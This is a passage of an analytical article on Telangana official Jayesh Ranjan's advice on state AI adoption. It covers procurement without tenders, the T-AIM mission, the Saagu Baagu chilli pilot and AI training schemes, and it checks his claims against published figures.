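# Jayesh Ranjan on how Indian states should adopt and govern AI

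## Who Jayesh Ranjan is and what an Indian state can decide about AI

Jayesh Ranjan is a senior officer of the Indian Administrative Service (IAS), the civil service whose members run national and state government departments under elected ministers. He works in Telangana, a southern state that separated from Andhra Pradesh in 2014 and whose capital is Hyderabad. He headed the state's information technology department for about ten years. In that time Telangana published one of India's first state policies on AI, the AI framework of 2020, and set up the Telangana AI Mission (T-AIM) to carry it out.

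In talks and interviews since about 2019, Ranjan has said that a state government that wants to use AI needs shared data and computing, a body responsible for delivery, a quick way to buy from startups, and training for very large numbers of people. He was running the state programme he was describing, so he is both well informed and an interested party. He was also speaking as a state official, and states hold only some of the powers over AI.

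### Posts and dates

Ranjan joined the IAS in 1992, so Indian newspapers call him a "1992 batch" officer. A 2019 profile from ISB, the Indian School of Business, lists more than 12 years of rural postings in areas such as tribal development and poverty, and two or three years each in tourism, industrial promotion and Hyderabad's urban development authority. By then he was principal secretary, the top official, of both Telangana's information technology department and its industries and commerce department. These two roles matter for his views on AI because he was looking for uses of technology inside government while also trying to bring technology companies to Hyderabad.

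The date he took over the IT department is less certain. Suares (2025), in *Ten years on, Telangana's investment poster boy, Jayesh Ranjan, transitions to CMO*, wrote both that he had held the post since the state's formation and that he had held it for ten years. Telangana was formed in June 2014, so the first claim would mean nearly eleven years. The safest estimate is about ten years.

His tenure in IT and industries ended on 27 April 2025, when the state government moved him to the Chief Minister's Office as special chief secretary (a grade above principal secretary) and chief executive of its Industry and Investment Cell. The post came with a unit called SPEED, meant to get investments approved quickly. Sanjay Kumar took over both IT and industries, according to Telangana Today's *Major reshuffle of IAS officers in Telangana* (2025).

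He stayed eight months, until the government made him head of urban development for the Hyderabad metropolitan area on 25 December 2025. A colleague complained in The News Minute's report on the move, *Telangana*, that shifting him just before the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos would hurt the state. The report names K Ramakrishna Rao as his successor at IT, apparently by mistake, since Rao had become chief secretary, the state's top civil servant, in the April reshuffle. In February 2026 Ranjan also became special officer for the three municipal corporations that had replaced Hyderabad's single one, Elets eGov reported.

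Since 28 October 2026 he has been Special Chief Secretary for Environment, Forests, Science and Technology and director general of EPTRI, the state's environmental training and research institute (Srinivas, *IAS Officers Including Jayesh Ranjan Transferred*, 2026). The day before, he had confirmed that he was seeking voluntary retirement, according to Prokerala's *Telangana transfers 12 IAS officers including Jayesh Ranjan* (2026). He would otherwise retire in September 2027 (Deccan Chronicle, *Jayesh Ranjan Likely to Opt for Voluntary Retirement*, 2026). It is unclear whether his application has been approved.

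Information technology is a separate department from the "science and technology" in Ranjan's new title. In June 2026 the government put it under the incoming chief secretary, Sanjay Jaju, together with industries and the investment cell, according to The News Minute's *Sanjay Jaju appointed new chief secretary of Telangana*. Ranjan has not headed the department behind the state's AI programme since April 2025. Until then he spoke about AI as the official in charge of it, but he has since had other duties.

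Some of Ranjan's former titles are still in circulation. The World Economic Forum's *Jayesh Ranjan* profile lists the investment-cell post at the top, though he left it in December 2025. Further down, in wording almost identical to ISB's, it uses the present tense for an even older post, principal secretary for industries and IT.

### What a secretary does, and for whom he speaks

Each department of an Indian state has a minister, who is a politician and answers to the legislature, and a secretary, who is a career officer and runs it. The secretary drafts policy for the minister to approve, manages the staff and budget, and deals with outside partners. ISB lists Ranjan's duties as writing policy frameworks, attracting investment, finding uses for IT in government, and promoting what it calls the digital empowerment of citizens. ICTforAg's *Jayesh Ranjan*, a speaker page from a 2023 conference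 on digital technology in farming, adds entrepreneurship and digital infrastructure.

A secretary who speaks at a conference is partly there to sell the state to investors, and the abstract of Ranjan's ICTforAg talk is a typical pitch. It opens with the failure of successive national governments to double farmers' incomes, then expresses Telangana's confidence that technology can do that and more. It adds that some of the tools had already shown "good results" in tests and were spreading to more farms, but it gives no figures. An outside analyst would have started with the figures, and would probably have been less quick to contrast national failures with Telangana's promise.

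An officer also has little to gain from criticising his own government in public. The government decides where he works, and it moved Ranjan three times in eighteen months. In April 2025 it moved him out of IT and, in the same order, removed Smita Sabharwal from the tourism department. Ranjan took over her tourism and culture posts. She had reshared an image critical of the government's part in a land dispute, and the police had sent her a notice to give a statement. The journalist Suares inferred that her transfer was an indirect reply, and other officers could infer the same.

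Ranjan ran the IT department for the Bharat Rashtra Samithi government that launched the AI framework. The Congress government that replaced it in December 2023 kept him on for more than a year, although Suares describes him as close to the previous IT minister, K T Rama Rao. In July 2024, after the ministers who began the programme had left office, he was still presenting the 2020 framework to a national audience. He did not necessarily share every view those ministers expressed, so their speeches are poor evidence of what he thinks.

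Ranjan's account of how a department works is therefore first-hand and valuable. But his counts of successes need checking against someone else's, and we can infer very little from his silence about a failure.

### What a state controls

India's Constitution divides the subjects of law-making into three lists, one for the central government (the Union List), one for the states, and one that they share. AI is on none of them. Abhivardhan and Singh (2025), in *Government with Algorithms*, note that the Constitution, written in 1949, gives states no special power over AI, but argue that states can still set up AI missions and schemes to promote the industry. They base this on the Sixth, Seventh and Eighth Schedules. Their argument must depend almost entirely on the Seventh, since the Sixth concerns tribal areas in the north-east and the Eighth is a list of languages.

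Under the Constitution of India's *Seventh Schedule*, the states have police, public health and hospitals, agriculture, land, local government, most industries, and the founding and regulation of universities. They also have their own civil servants and the upkeep of land records. AI comes in through these subjects. Within national law, a state government can decide:

- whether its police use software to search for faces, and whether its hospitals use a screening tool for disease
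- which suppliers its departments buy from, and on what terms
- whether a company gets land or a subsidy for a data centre
- which of its records, on crops or land for example, a startup may work with
- what its own universities and training bodies teach (in Telangana these include TASK, the state's skills academy)

A state can also attach conditions. Tamil Nadu's 2024 policy on safe and ethical AI includes a scoring method for AI systems, purchasing guidance and a monitoring committee across departments, according to the central government's National e-Governance Division (NeGD).

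The central government's list gives it more power than the states to make general rules. It includes telephones, broadcasting and similar communications, trade between states, foreign trade, banking, insurance, patents and copyright, and standards in higher education. Parliament can also take control of an industry by declaring that the public interest requires it, and it can legislate on any subject missing from all three lists. A general law on AI would most likely rest on some mix of these powers. A national law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, already covers personal data.

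At the central level, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads on AI policy and released the national AI governance guidelines. Regulators such as the Reserve Bank of India oversee the use of AI in their own sectors.

In practice, Telangana can refuse to buy a model or set conditions on buying it, but it has no obvious way to bind the model's developer in Bengaluru or California when the customer is someone else. A state influences AI mostly as a large customer with land, money and records to offer. This partly explains why Ranjan's advice focuses so heavily on institutions and purchasing, which a state secretary can change.

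A state that has these powers may not use them. Abhivardhan and Singh reviewed AI initiatives in five states and found many of them vague, without timelines and sometimes without a clear budget. Maharashtra had a taskforce and signed memoranda with partners including Google, but little concrete activity. Karnataka had a stipend programme for at most 200 students. Uttar Pradesh was still drafting its policy. Telangana is not among the five, so the review is not evidence for or against Ranjan's claims about his own state. But it does suggest that governments announce AI projects and then don't carry them out, which is the problem he has talked about most.

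### The IndiaAI Mission

The central government's other great advantage is money. In March 2024 the national cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees, about $1.25 billion, over five years. A division of MeitY runs it. PIB's *Transforming India with AI* (2025), a briefing by the government's press office, gives the mission's seven parts and how far each had got by October 2025:

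- Computing: the mission offers graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run AI models, at a subsidised 65 rupees an hour. The first target was 10,000 chips and the count had reached 38,000.
- Applications: the mission had approved 30 by July 2025, under a programme for Indian problems in areas such as health, farming and climate.
- Datasets: a platform called AIKosh held more than 3,000 datasets and 243 ready-made models.
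- Foundation models: these are large general-purpose models, built here on Indian data and languages. More than 500 proposals came in, and four startups won support in the first phase.
- Skills: the plan is to support 13,500 students, from undergraduates to doctoral researchers. A little over 200 had received fellowships by July 2025.
- Startup finance: this includes help for ten companies to expand into Europe.
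- Safe and trusted AI: eight research projects had won support in the first round, on subjects such as bias, privacy and auditing.

Sources differ on whether the 38,000 chips are already available. PIB treats them as available, but Nandi (2026), writing four months later in *Blueprint For a Federal AI Strategy*, describes them as planned.

States appear in this list mainly as helpers. For instance, they and the centrally run territories nominated 174 training institutes and polytechnics to host data and AI labs. But the mission also affects what a state has to provide itself. Ranjan counts shared computing among a state's needs, and a startup in Hyderabad can now turn to the central government for some of it.

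Nandi criticises national policy for concentrating on inputs (data, models and infrastructure) when economic growth depends just as much on adoption. Because adoption happens in particular places, near particular industries, Nandi wants a federal strategy built around five regional hubs, including Hyderabad. By Nandi's count, Telangana has 9 per cent of India's AI startups, against 20 per cent for Karnataka, the state around Bengaluru. In the innovation ranking Nandi uses, Bengaluru is 21st in the world and Hyderabad is 102nd.

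Nandi writes about firms, and a factory adopting AI has little in common with a health department adopting it. The argument still leads to the same conclusion as the constitutional lists, which is that New Delhi can pay for chips and models, but state officials have to get them into clinics and farm offices.

### The record of his talks

Ranjan's views on AI have to be put together from separate occasions, and the texts vary a good deal in quality. Three of them show the range:

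- 2019: an interview with ETGovernment, the Economic Times group's news site on public administration, for a readership of officials and the companies that supply them. It survives as the outlet's published text. He was then running both IT and industries.
- November 2023: the ICTforAg talk, on digital projects in Telangana's farming, for people who work on technology in agriculture. A two-paragraph abstract survives, and AI is not mentioned in it by name.
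- July 2024: a keynote at the Global IndiaAI Summit in New Delhi, which he gave jointly with Sanket Bhondve, a joint secretary at MeitY. Some 2,000 experts, officials and company people attended the two-day summit and more than 10,000 followed online; the audience for his own session was presumably smaller. A single paragraph survives, in the official summit report on the site of GPAI, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence.

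Ranjan has also travelled with ministers to summits from Davos to Japan, according to Suares, who calls him the face of many high-profile events in Hyderabad.

The July 2024 paragraph bears most directly on how a state gets AI into use, but it is awkward to rely on. It is a summary that switches between what sounds like Ranjan speaking and what sounds like an official describing Telangana. A closing quotation mark appears partway through with no opening one, so a reader cannot tell where his own words begin. It is safe to attribute the paragraph's claims to him as the gist of what he told the summit, though the exact wording may be that of whoever took the notes.

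## How he says a state gets AI into use

Ranjan told the Global IndiaAI Summit in July 2024 that governments plan AI projects and then fail to carry them out because nobody is responsible for doing so. In GPAI's summary, he calls this the "sole reason" for the failure. His remedy was an independent institution to carry out the plans. In Telangana, that institution is T-AIM.

The diagnosis fits what Abhivardhan and Singh found in other states, where plans often had no timeline or clear budget. But "sole" overstates it. In the same session Alpan Raval, chief scientist at Wadhwani AI, which works on tuberculosis care, described other obstacles: a continuous supply of data was hard to get, and the health system could be slow to act on the patients a model had flagged. He expected those delays to last until acting on the flags became part of the health programme's regular guidelines. Rama Devi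 Lanka, who ran the emerging technologies wing of Ranjan's own department, told INDIAai, the central government's AI portal, that farm data sat in scattered departments in formats that algorithms could not use. Someone with clear responsibility could work on these problems, which may be what Ranjan meant, but the data would still need cleaning after that person was appointed.

### T-AIM

The state had set up the Telangana AI Mission (T-AIM) with NASSCOM, the technology industry's trade association, by June 2020. The Government of Telangana's *Artificial Intelligence* page describes it as a dedicated team of experts that drives all six parts of the state's AI framework. Its best-documented activity is Revv Up, a support programme for AI startups. NASSCOM also supplied staff. T-AIM's page for the programme lists two NASSCOM managers alongside Ranjan, Lanka, a state technology fellow and Snehanshu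 Mitra, the head of T-AIM.

It is unclear how independent this was. The two officials at the top of the list ran the department whose policy T-AIM was carrying out, and NASSCOM represents companies that may want to sell to the state. NASSCOM is a useful partner for finding startups, but it may be less suited to reporting that a supplier's product has failed. Ranjan's argument depends on someone being accountable, yet neither the department's page nor the summary of his keynote explains whom T-AIM answers to or what happens if it misses a target.

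Two months after the keynote, the Government of Telangana published a new AI strategy, *AI-Powered Telangana*, with a foreword by Ranjan. It does not mention T-AIM. Under the strategy, an advisory council working with the Chief Minister's Office sets the direction, and the IT department's emerging technologies wing takes the policy to other departments. T-AIM may still have been operating, since Nasscom's *Vision to Reality*, a showcase for the same September 2024 summit in Hyderabad, praised it. But Ranjan had recommended an independent institution to a national audience in July, and by September his own department had most of the work.

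### From the framework to the first customer

The method Ranjan describes starts with a published plan and a year of publicity. In October 2019, the minister, K T Rama Rao, announced at a meeting with NASSCOM's president that 2020 would be the "Year of AI", according to Tech Observer's *Telangana government to celebrate 2020 as year of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). This may explain why sources date the framework differently. Gupta (2024), in *Telangana is Walking the Talk in AI With 52 Use Cases*, the fullest press report of the keynote, dates it to 2019, while GPAI's summary gives 2020. The document is dated June 2020, so work on it probably began in 2019.

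The Government of Telangana's *Telangana's AI Framework* (2020) has six pillars: data and computing, skills, ethics and privacy, research, adoption, and an investment fund. Its focus areas are healthcare, farming, transport, education and law enforcement. The state lined up 12 partner organisations and 74 events for the Year of AI. Ranjan said in May 2021 that more than 60 of the events had gone ahead despite the pandemic, according to Telangana Today's *AI adoption major focus for Telangana* (2021).

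The next step is data. The state's open data portal held 192 datasets in 2020, and the government promised to have datasets for all five areas ready within two years. It also planned an exchange where companies could add their own data and use other people's for a small fee. Progress was slow, and Lanka said that startups had to do much of the cleaning themselves. The 2024 strategy still included a grade, the lowest of three, for government records that nobody had digitised.

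Computing was easier, because universities and national laboratories already had machines. By May 2021, Ranjan said, the state had set up two high-performance facilities, at the technological university JNTU and IIT Hyderabad, and the one at JNTU would be open to outside researchers. T-AIM later helped arrange agreements with IIT Hyderabad and C-DAC, a national computing centre, to give 142 startups affordable access to public supercomputers. Access to C-DAC's was free for a limited period (Outlook India's *Telangana AI Mission enables start-ups to access AI computing resources*).

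Those 142 startups came through Revv Up, an accelerator that T-AIM launched in June 2021 (Telangana Today's *Telangana AI Mission launches accelerator programme for AI startups* (2021)). Telangana Today reported that it offered mentoring, technical resources and introductions to government and industry, charged no fee and took no equity. Applicants were expected to have a basic working product, and T-AIM preferred firms with no more than 30 people.

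In the last step, the state buys the startup's product. Ranjan told startups at the summit that this would be the most important of several ways the state would help them. "We'll give you your first work order, possibly without any process," he said, according to Gupta's report, adding that there would be no bids or competition. The startup could then show other buyers that a government already used its product.

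### Buying without a tender

A tender makes the buyer publish what it wants, consider offers from anyone who qualifies, and choose by criteria it fixed beforehand. This protects the public from favouritism, inflated prices and suppliers who can't do the work, and it gives auditors a record to check. But tenders can be almost impossible for a new company to win, because they take months and often require years of turnover and similar past contracts, which a startup by definition lacks.

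India's General Financial Rules of 2017 let a central government department buy from a single supplier in an emergency, or when only one firm makes what it needs. They also let the department relax its requirements for past turnover and experience when the bidder is a startup. States have their own rules, however, and neither account of the keynote identifies the Telangana rule that would cover a no-bid order or gives an upper limit on the order's value.

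Skipping the tender is easiest to justify when the order is small. Nobody yet knows whether the tool works, and the department may learn more from a cheap trial than from writing a long specification. But an official who can hand out work "without any process" could give it to the wrong people. Ranjan offered the direct route to homegrown Hyderabad startups, so a better product from Pune might never be considered. The trial supplier also has an advantage later, because it knows the department and may have shaped what the department thinks it needs.

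The state's written policies are more cautious than the speech. In the 2020 framework, the Government of Telangana planned to turn public problems into competitions. It would fund a few suppliers for a fixed number of months and, if the results were promising, become the first customer. It hoped to run about four such programmes a year. The 2024 strategy is to identify a problem, look for early solutions, run pilots, and scale up the successful ones through requests for proposals, a form of competitive buying. Lanka told INDIAai about a middle course, in which only startups could respond to a request for farming proposals.

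Ranjan's offer fits with these documents if the no-bid order covers only the trial and a competition follows. That would be sensible, especially if the state published every such order. But the offer he made at the summit had no such limits. GPAI's summary also describes the state as "poised" to award work this way, which sounds more like an offer than an established practice.

A startup that gets its first order may still struggle to win a second. In September 2023 the state invited companies to help expand its main AI farming project. The Government of Telangana's *Request for Expression of Interest for 'Saagu Baagu' Project 2.0* (2023) put startups in a separate category, but defined them as firms with revenue above 50 million rupees, roughly $600,000. Many companies of the kind Revv Up preferred would earn less than that. They could combine their turnover with that of partners in a consortium,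 but even companies on the approved list were not guaranteed work.

### The 52 use cases

Ranjan said that Telangana had rolled out 52 AI use cases in four years, and that this showed it had a tested way to buy AI. Gupta adds that 14 departments had adopted AI tools. The number of use cases is weak evidence that the purchasing method works, because a department can start using AI without buying anything, for example by joining a company's trial or accepting a project that a charity pays for.

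Neither account lists the 52, so an outsider cannot work out from them how many were pilots or how many still run. Gupta gives two examples, a drug-screening questionnaire called Mitra and an anti-poaching tool that came out of a hackathon and had been through trials in wildlife reserves. The next best evidence is Nasscom's showcase, which appeared two months later and covers six government projects:

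- ADeX, a catalogue and permission system for farm data. Startups had begun to build on it.
- Agricultural Land Understanding, a project with Google to map field boundaries from satellite images and land records. It was in the final phase of development.
- iRASTE, which fits buses with devices that warn drivers of danger. Nasscom calls it a pilot.
- Krishi RASTAA, a portable soil tester. A pilot in one district had reached 1,900 farmers.
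- Saagu Baagu, a package of digital services for chilli farmers, and the furthest along.
- VanNetra, which sorts photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. It was a pilot in two tiger reserves.

If these were the projects the state most wanted to show, many of the others were probably pilots too. That is a guess, but "use case" is a loose term. In 2021 Ranjan counted about 80 technology solutions in farming alone, which the state had passed to its agricultural university for research.

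The bus project has the most striking result. Buses with the devices had 33 per cent fewer accidents than buses without them between April 2023 and February 2024. The devices may well have helped, but Nasscom doesn't explain how the operator chose which buses got them. If the equipped buses ran on easier routes or had better drivers, some of the difference would have appeared without the devices. Assigning the devices at random would have separated their effect from that of routes and drivers.

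According to GPAI's summary, more than 150 startups "have been launched"; according to Gupta's report, they "have been supported". The Revv Up programme took 42 startups in its first intake, 38 in its second and 62 in its third (The Hans India's *Telalnana State AI Mission selects 42 startups for 'Revv Up'*; Telangana Today's *T-AIM selects 62 AI startups for Revv Up programme* (2022)). That makes 142 by December 2022, so "over 150" by mid-2024 is believable. "Supported" is the correct word, because these companies existed before they applied, and the first intake came from ten Indian states.

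### Chilli farmers in Khammam

Saagu Baagu, which means "agricultural advancement", is the most fully documented deployment. Ranjan co-signed the foreword to the World Economic Forum's report on its first phase, *Scaling Agritech at the Last Mile* (2023). The pilot ran with chilli farmers in Khammam district from May 2022 to March 2023. Chilli is an expensive and risky crop, and traders usually set the price after inspecting the harvest, so small farmers have little basis for negotiating.

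Digital Green, a non-profit, ran the project with three companies. Farmers got advice through videos and a WhatsApp chatbot, timed to the age of their crop. A machine tested their soil in 20 minutes, while laboratory tests had taken more than 20 days. At the market, another machine graded the chillies and issued a quality certificate, and an online platform connected farmers to buyers.

More than 7,000 farmers enrolled. The Forum's larger figure, 17,408, counts people who attended sessions on pests and disease and received advice, whether or not they enrolled. By March 2023, 3,976 farmers had received grades for their chillies. Early sales through the project brought in 1,870 rupees (about $23) more per 100 kilograms than traditional channels, partly because farmers saved on commission, transport and packaging.

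That comparison is between ways of selling, and farmers who try a new platform may already have better chillies or more confidence. The World Economic Forum has since made a larger claim, that yield per acre rose 21 per cent. NITI Aayog, the central government's policy think tank, repeated that figure, added an 11 per cent improvement in prices and lower use of inputs, and called the results "promising and replicable" (Deccan Chronicle's *NITI Aayog lauds Telangana's AI booster for agriculture*).

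These numbers conflict with Nasscom's. A farmer who sells 21 per cent more chilli at an 11 per cent higher price takes in about 34 per cent more money (1.21 × 1.11 = 1.34). If costs also fall, as Nasscom reports, net income must rise by more than 34 per cent, but Nasscom puts the increase at nearly 20 per cent. The figures can't all describe the same group, so perhaps they come from different farmers or seasons.

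Nasscom does mention an outside evaluation, in which most farmers were satisfied with the grading service and wanted to keep using it. These findings are useful, but they don't measure income. IDinsight's *Final Evaluation Report* (2021) describes a more rigorous test elsewhere of a pilot for cashew farmers that used Digital Green's data-sharing platform. The evaluators ran a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the service. A similar trial in Khammam would have shown how much of the gain came from the project and how much from the weather or the chilli market.

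In July 2023 the plan was to reach 20,000 farmers in the project's second phase and 100,000 by 2025, according to Telangana Today's *Saagu Baagu*. By September the target was 500,000 farmers, in ten districts and five crops. But Nasscom's figure for farmers who used the grading service from 2022 to 2024 is "nearly 4,000", almost exactly the total for March 2023, so that service, at least, seems to have stopped growing when the pilot ended. Farmers were asking the government to get markets to accept the certificates, which are of no use if traders ignore them.

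Money may be part of the explanation. The Gates Foundation paid Digital Green to run the pilot. For the expansion, the Government of Telangana said it would pay nothing and told partners to find their own funds, possibly by charging farmers' groups. It offered data, introductions, field staff and the university's advice, which are valuable but do not amount to a first work order. Saagu Baagu is therefore poor evidence for Ranjan's purchasing method.

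It supports his diagnosis better. The agriculture department, which already dealt with farmers, was the project's named lead, and a named partner was responsible for delivery. The Forum does not list T-AIM among the partners whose roles it sets out.

### What he tells other states

Ranjan's main advice to other governments is to make an institution responsible for delivery and to settle in advance how departments will buy AI. He told the summit that many governments he knew were serious about AI but got stuck on purchasing, whereas Telangana had "figured this out" and had a good template. He also described the IndiaAI Mission's framework as close to Telangana's, though he didn't claim that the central government had copied it.

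He is surely right that purchasing is a bottleneck. The template is harder to assess, because neither account of the keynote describes a document that officials in another state could use, such as a model contract or a set of approval rules, or names a state that has adopted it. Tamil Nadu's IT minister attended the launch of the Saagu Baagu report in July 2023, which is a sign of interest in the farming project but not in the purchasing template. South First's *Telangana's lessons for India's AI journey* (2026), an admiring opinion piece, recommends Telangana's data exchange, training and startup support to the rest of India but doesn't mention the template.

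### The 2024 targets

Telangana's September 2024 strategy set targets that are easier to check than a count of use cases. The state wants AI to improve services for more than 10 million people, over a quarter of its population, by the end of 2027. Every department is to appoint an AI officer to advance the advisory council's plans there and prepare its data and staff for AI. The state also aimed to raise the productivity of 200,000 officials by more than 20 per cent by the end of 2025, and promised to measure their productivity before and after training.

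The department officers arguably address Ranjan's complaint better than T-AIM did. An outside body can find a startup and arrange a trial, but it can't make a hospital or a farm office change how it works. An officer inside the department has a better chance of doing that, provided the post comes with time and authority.

The clearest progress is on data. The Telangana Data Exchange (TGDeX) extends the idea of the farm exchange, ADeX, to other subjects. In an undated article for Elets eGov, T. Ravikiran, the state's commissioner of electronic services, said the exchange now includes the open data portal and gives users access to graphics processors for trying out models. He said a first "Grand Challenge" had produced six use cases, and workshops with departments had identified another 30 to 35 possible ones, which officials were narrowing down for the next round. He plans to add data from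 outside government later.

A working exchange exists, but it arrived well after the date the 2020 framework implied. Six finished use cases fall far short of 10 million people, unless one or two of them are very large. It is a little odd that a state with 52 use cases already running in 14 departments needed workshops to find 30 more candidates. Perhaps the earlier ones were small or had ended.

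Neither Ravikiran nor South First says how many people have been served or how many departments have an AI officer. South First's piece appeared about eighteen months before the end-of-2027 deadline. The productivity deadline has passed, and neither mentions a result. South First reports that T-Hub, the state's startup incubator, supported more than 1,750 startups over two years, but the target was about the public rather than companies.

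### Money for growing companies

Ranjan has been franker about the startups' finances. In Outlook Business' *Telangana IT Secretary Interview*, given while he was still IT secretary, he agreed with the interviewer that Hyderabad was short of late-stage funding, the large investments that let an established startup expand. He said the city had too few venture capital firms, the top startups operated elsewhere, and investors saw Hyderabad's talent and access to customers as limited. He wanted a study of funding models in other states and countries, followed by a government policy.

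This seems to conflict with GPAI's summary of the keynote, which describes the startups as having "satisfactory valuation and funding". Both could be true if young companies were raising their first money but older ones were struggling to raise more. A first work order might help a startup reach customers, but it is far too small to replace a large investor. The 2020 framework promised a fund for AI startups with a social purpose. On the IT department's web page, the framework still has six pillars, but the fund is no longer one of them.

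## Training students and workers in AI

Training is the easiest part of Ranjan's advice for a state to carry out by itself, since it already runs universities and skills bodies. In Telangana, a state university made an AI course compulsory for its engineering students, and TASK, the state's skills academy, offered voluntary courses from technology companies. At the time, Ranjan was running both the university and the department that TASK belongs to.

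### A course every engineer had to pass

At the July 2024 summit, Ranjan said that Jawaharlal Nehru Technological University, Hyderabad (JNTUH) made a basic AI course compulsory in every branch of engineering while he was its acting vice-chancellor. "It was not just a formality," he said, according to Gupta. Students had to attend classes and pass exams, and those who enjoyed the course could go on to advanced ones.

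The terms of eight vice-chancellors ended on the same day, and the state government put IAS officers in charge of their universities, The Hindu reported. Ranjan was given JNTUH. The matching order for Kakatiya University is dated 24 July 2019. Telangana Today's *Telangana government appoints Vice-Chancellors to 10 universities* (2021) reports that JNTUH got a regular vice-chancellor in May 2021, so Ranjan ran it for about 22 months while also running two government departments.

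He must have had little time for the university, but the arrangement put one person in charge of both the state's AI programme and a major source of its engineers. The course was developed quickly. A board of studies met on 16 March 2020 to frame the syllabus, according to JNTUH, and colleges were to start teaching it in the academic year 2020-21. This fits Ranjan's argument that plans succeed when somebody is responsible for them.

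The university's circular to its colleges supports his description. JNTUH required third-year students to take three hours of AI lectures a week for one semester, and a similar cyber security course in the other. They had to attend and pass, and both subjects went on their marks sheets. But the AI course carried no credits and had no laboratory hours.

The syllabus was old-fashioned even for 2020. It covers search methods, formal logic, reasoning with probabilities, some simple machine learning, and expert systems, which are programs that apply rules written by specialists. The textbook is a 2010 edition. The syllabus leaves out neural networks, the technique behind today's chatbots. The course objectives list Markov models, but none of the five units includes them.

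Newer material was available. In December 2019 TASK had given college teachers a five-day course on machine learning and deep learning, which uses large neural networks, according to *Task*, Goutham's interview with the academy's then chief executive, Shrikant Sinha. A civil engineer with one semester for AI would probably gain more from learning to check a model's output than from studying expert systems. In the syllabus's defence, logic and probability date slowly, while a course on the popular tools of 2020 would be nearly useless now.

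JNTUH does not seem to have published how many students took or passed the course, but a reasonable guess is that it reached tens of thousands a year. *Convocation Report* (Reddy, 2022) lists 171 affiliated engineering colleges, more than 300,000 students in all, and 104,875 undergraduate degrees over two years. That is about 52,000 graduates a year, but the figure includes pharmacists, and 43 of the affiliated colleges were autonomous, which usually means they can set their own syllabuses.

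The attendance rule must have been hard to enforce at first, because the pandemic had moved classes online. JNTUH's *Newsletter for the Year 2020-21* reports that nearly 75 per cent of students attended online classes. That figure covers all subjects, so attendance at the AI lectures may have been higher or lower.

The course continued after Ranjan left. For 2022-23, JNTUH renamed it "Fundamentals of AI" and kept the same syllabus. Students taking AI degrees could skip it but had to study Indian knowledge traditions instead.

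JNTUH has probably dropped the 2020 requirement for students under its 2022 regulations, though it may have kept it in another form. The *R22 B.Tech. AI & DS Syllabus*, which is part of those regulations, lists "Fundamentals of AI" as an open elective, which students normally choose from outside their own branch, and a university would not usually offer a compulsory course as an elective. According to Telangana Today, the state's higher education council has since planned compulsory courses in emerging technologies that students in the core engineering branches would again only need to pass. That plan would make less sense if the 2020 requirement still applied.

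JNTUH added degrees in AI and data science in 2020-21. *Pursue AI and Data Science at JNTU-H* (Akula, October 2021) reported that students in conventional branches could add an honours or minor programme in these subjects.

### How TASK works

TASK started in about 2015 as a non-profit under the IT department. The first problem it took on was that few graduates could get hired. Sujiv Nair, then its chief executive, said only 7 or 8 per cent of engineering graduates got a job directly from campus (Dubey, 2016, *Telangana's unique TASK to enhance employability through skills and knowledge*).

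Once a college registers with TASK, its students can sign up. A technology company supplies a course, often trains the college's teachers to deliver it, and puts its name on the certificate. TASK brings in employers through job fairs, recruitment days at colleges, and a website where companies advertise entry-level jobs. By about 2020 it had 676 registered colleges, and nearly 65 per cent of its students came from what Sinha called underserved communities.

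Students get cheap training, employers get recruits they haven't paid to train, and the company supplying the course gets young engineers who know its products. Nair openly told Dubey that TASK's agreement with Samsung was meant to help the company spread its Tizen operating system among engineering students. Students would rather learn skills that many employers want. The two aims often overlap, but someone at TASK has to notice when they don't.

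### The 2020 plan to train 30,000

On 12 November 2020, TASK and the state higher education council launched a scheme with Microsoft and NASSCOM to teach AI to 30,000 young people in Telangana. This was the state's share of the national campaign "March to Million", which aimed to train a million by 2021. According to Telangana Today's *TASK, TSCHE, Microsoft and Nasscom to train 30,000 TS youth in AI* (2020), students of any subject could join. They would study online modules, attend workshops and virtual classes, complete an assignment, and receive a certificate from Microsoft and NASSCOM.

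At the launch, Ranjan said the scheme would improve the state's "talent pool" and make Telangana more attractive to global companies looking to invest. Tech Observer's *Telangana onboards Microsoft, Nasscom to skill 30K youths in AI* has a slightly longer version of his statement, in which he also thanks the two partners.

This is a good argument for a state to make, and Ranjan was also the official in charge of attracting investment. Sinha made it more bluntly, saying that investors could get trained entry-level staff through TASK without paying to recruit or train them. But if the investors don't come, a larger pool of candidates doesn't help the candidates, because more people with the same certificate compete for the same jobs.

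Eleven months later, in October 2021, Mohan (2021) interviewed the head of T-AIM for *T-AIM targets at training 30,000 people in AI*. The number appears only in the headline, and the interview is about startups, farming and a proposed investment fund. This could well be the Microsoft scheme's target, since the number matches and NASSCOM was a partner in both the scheme and T-AIM. But T-AIM was not among the partners at the scheme's 2020 launch, so it could also be a separate plan. If it was the same target, the state had apparently not reached it by October 2021.

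### Who finished and who got a job

No public count seems to exist of how many of the 30,000 enrolled, earned a certificate or found work. TASK's own figures are older or rougher, and they mix up people who registered, people who trained and people who were hired. Separating them leaves a lot of gaps:

| Programme | Registered or trained | Certified | Hired | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASK's first year, to March 2016 | 15,000 trained | No figure | 2,000 | Dubey |
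| Finishing schools in three districts, by 2016 | 178 trained | No figure | 70 | Dubey |
| Electronics courses, by 2016 | About 1,000 trained | No separate figure | At least 150, including self-employed | Dubey |
| All TASK programmes, about 2020 | 187,000 registered, including over 60,000 current students | No figure | "40 to 50 percent", a rough estimate | Goutham |
| Microsoft and NASSCOM scheme, 2020 | Target of 30,000 | No figure | No figure | Tech Observer |

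The 2016 figures give hiring rates of about 13 per cent across TASK, 15 per cent for the electronics courses, and 39 per cent for the finishing schools, which taught technical and soft skills. The finishing schools' result is the most encouraging, because in at least one of the three districts many of the graduates had already failed several job interviews, but it comes from a very small group. Some of the 70 would surely have found work anyway, and nobody can say how many without a similar group who missed the course.

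Sinha's estimate of 40 to 50 per cent is much higher, and there are reasons to doubt it. He said around 30 per cent went on to higher education and 10 to 20 per cent became self-employed or joined a family business. At the top of those ranges the three groups add up to 100 per cent, which would leave nobody unemployed. It is also unclear whether the percentages are of 187,000 people or 60,000, so 50 per cent could mean about 94,000 jobs or 30,000.

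TASK could improve on this fairly cheaply, since it already registers the students and advertises the jobs. For each course, it could publish how many people started, how many passed, and how many had a job six months later. Comparing those who took the course with similar students at the same colleges who didn't take it would give some idea of whether it made a difference. A large number of trained people may be enough to attract investors, but a student deciding whether to spend a semester on a course needs these other figures.

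### Warnings about jobs

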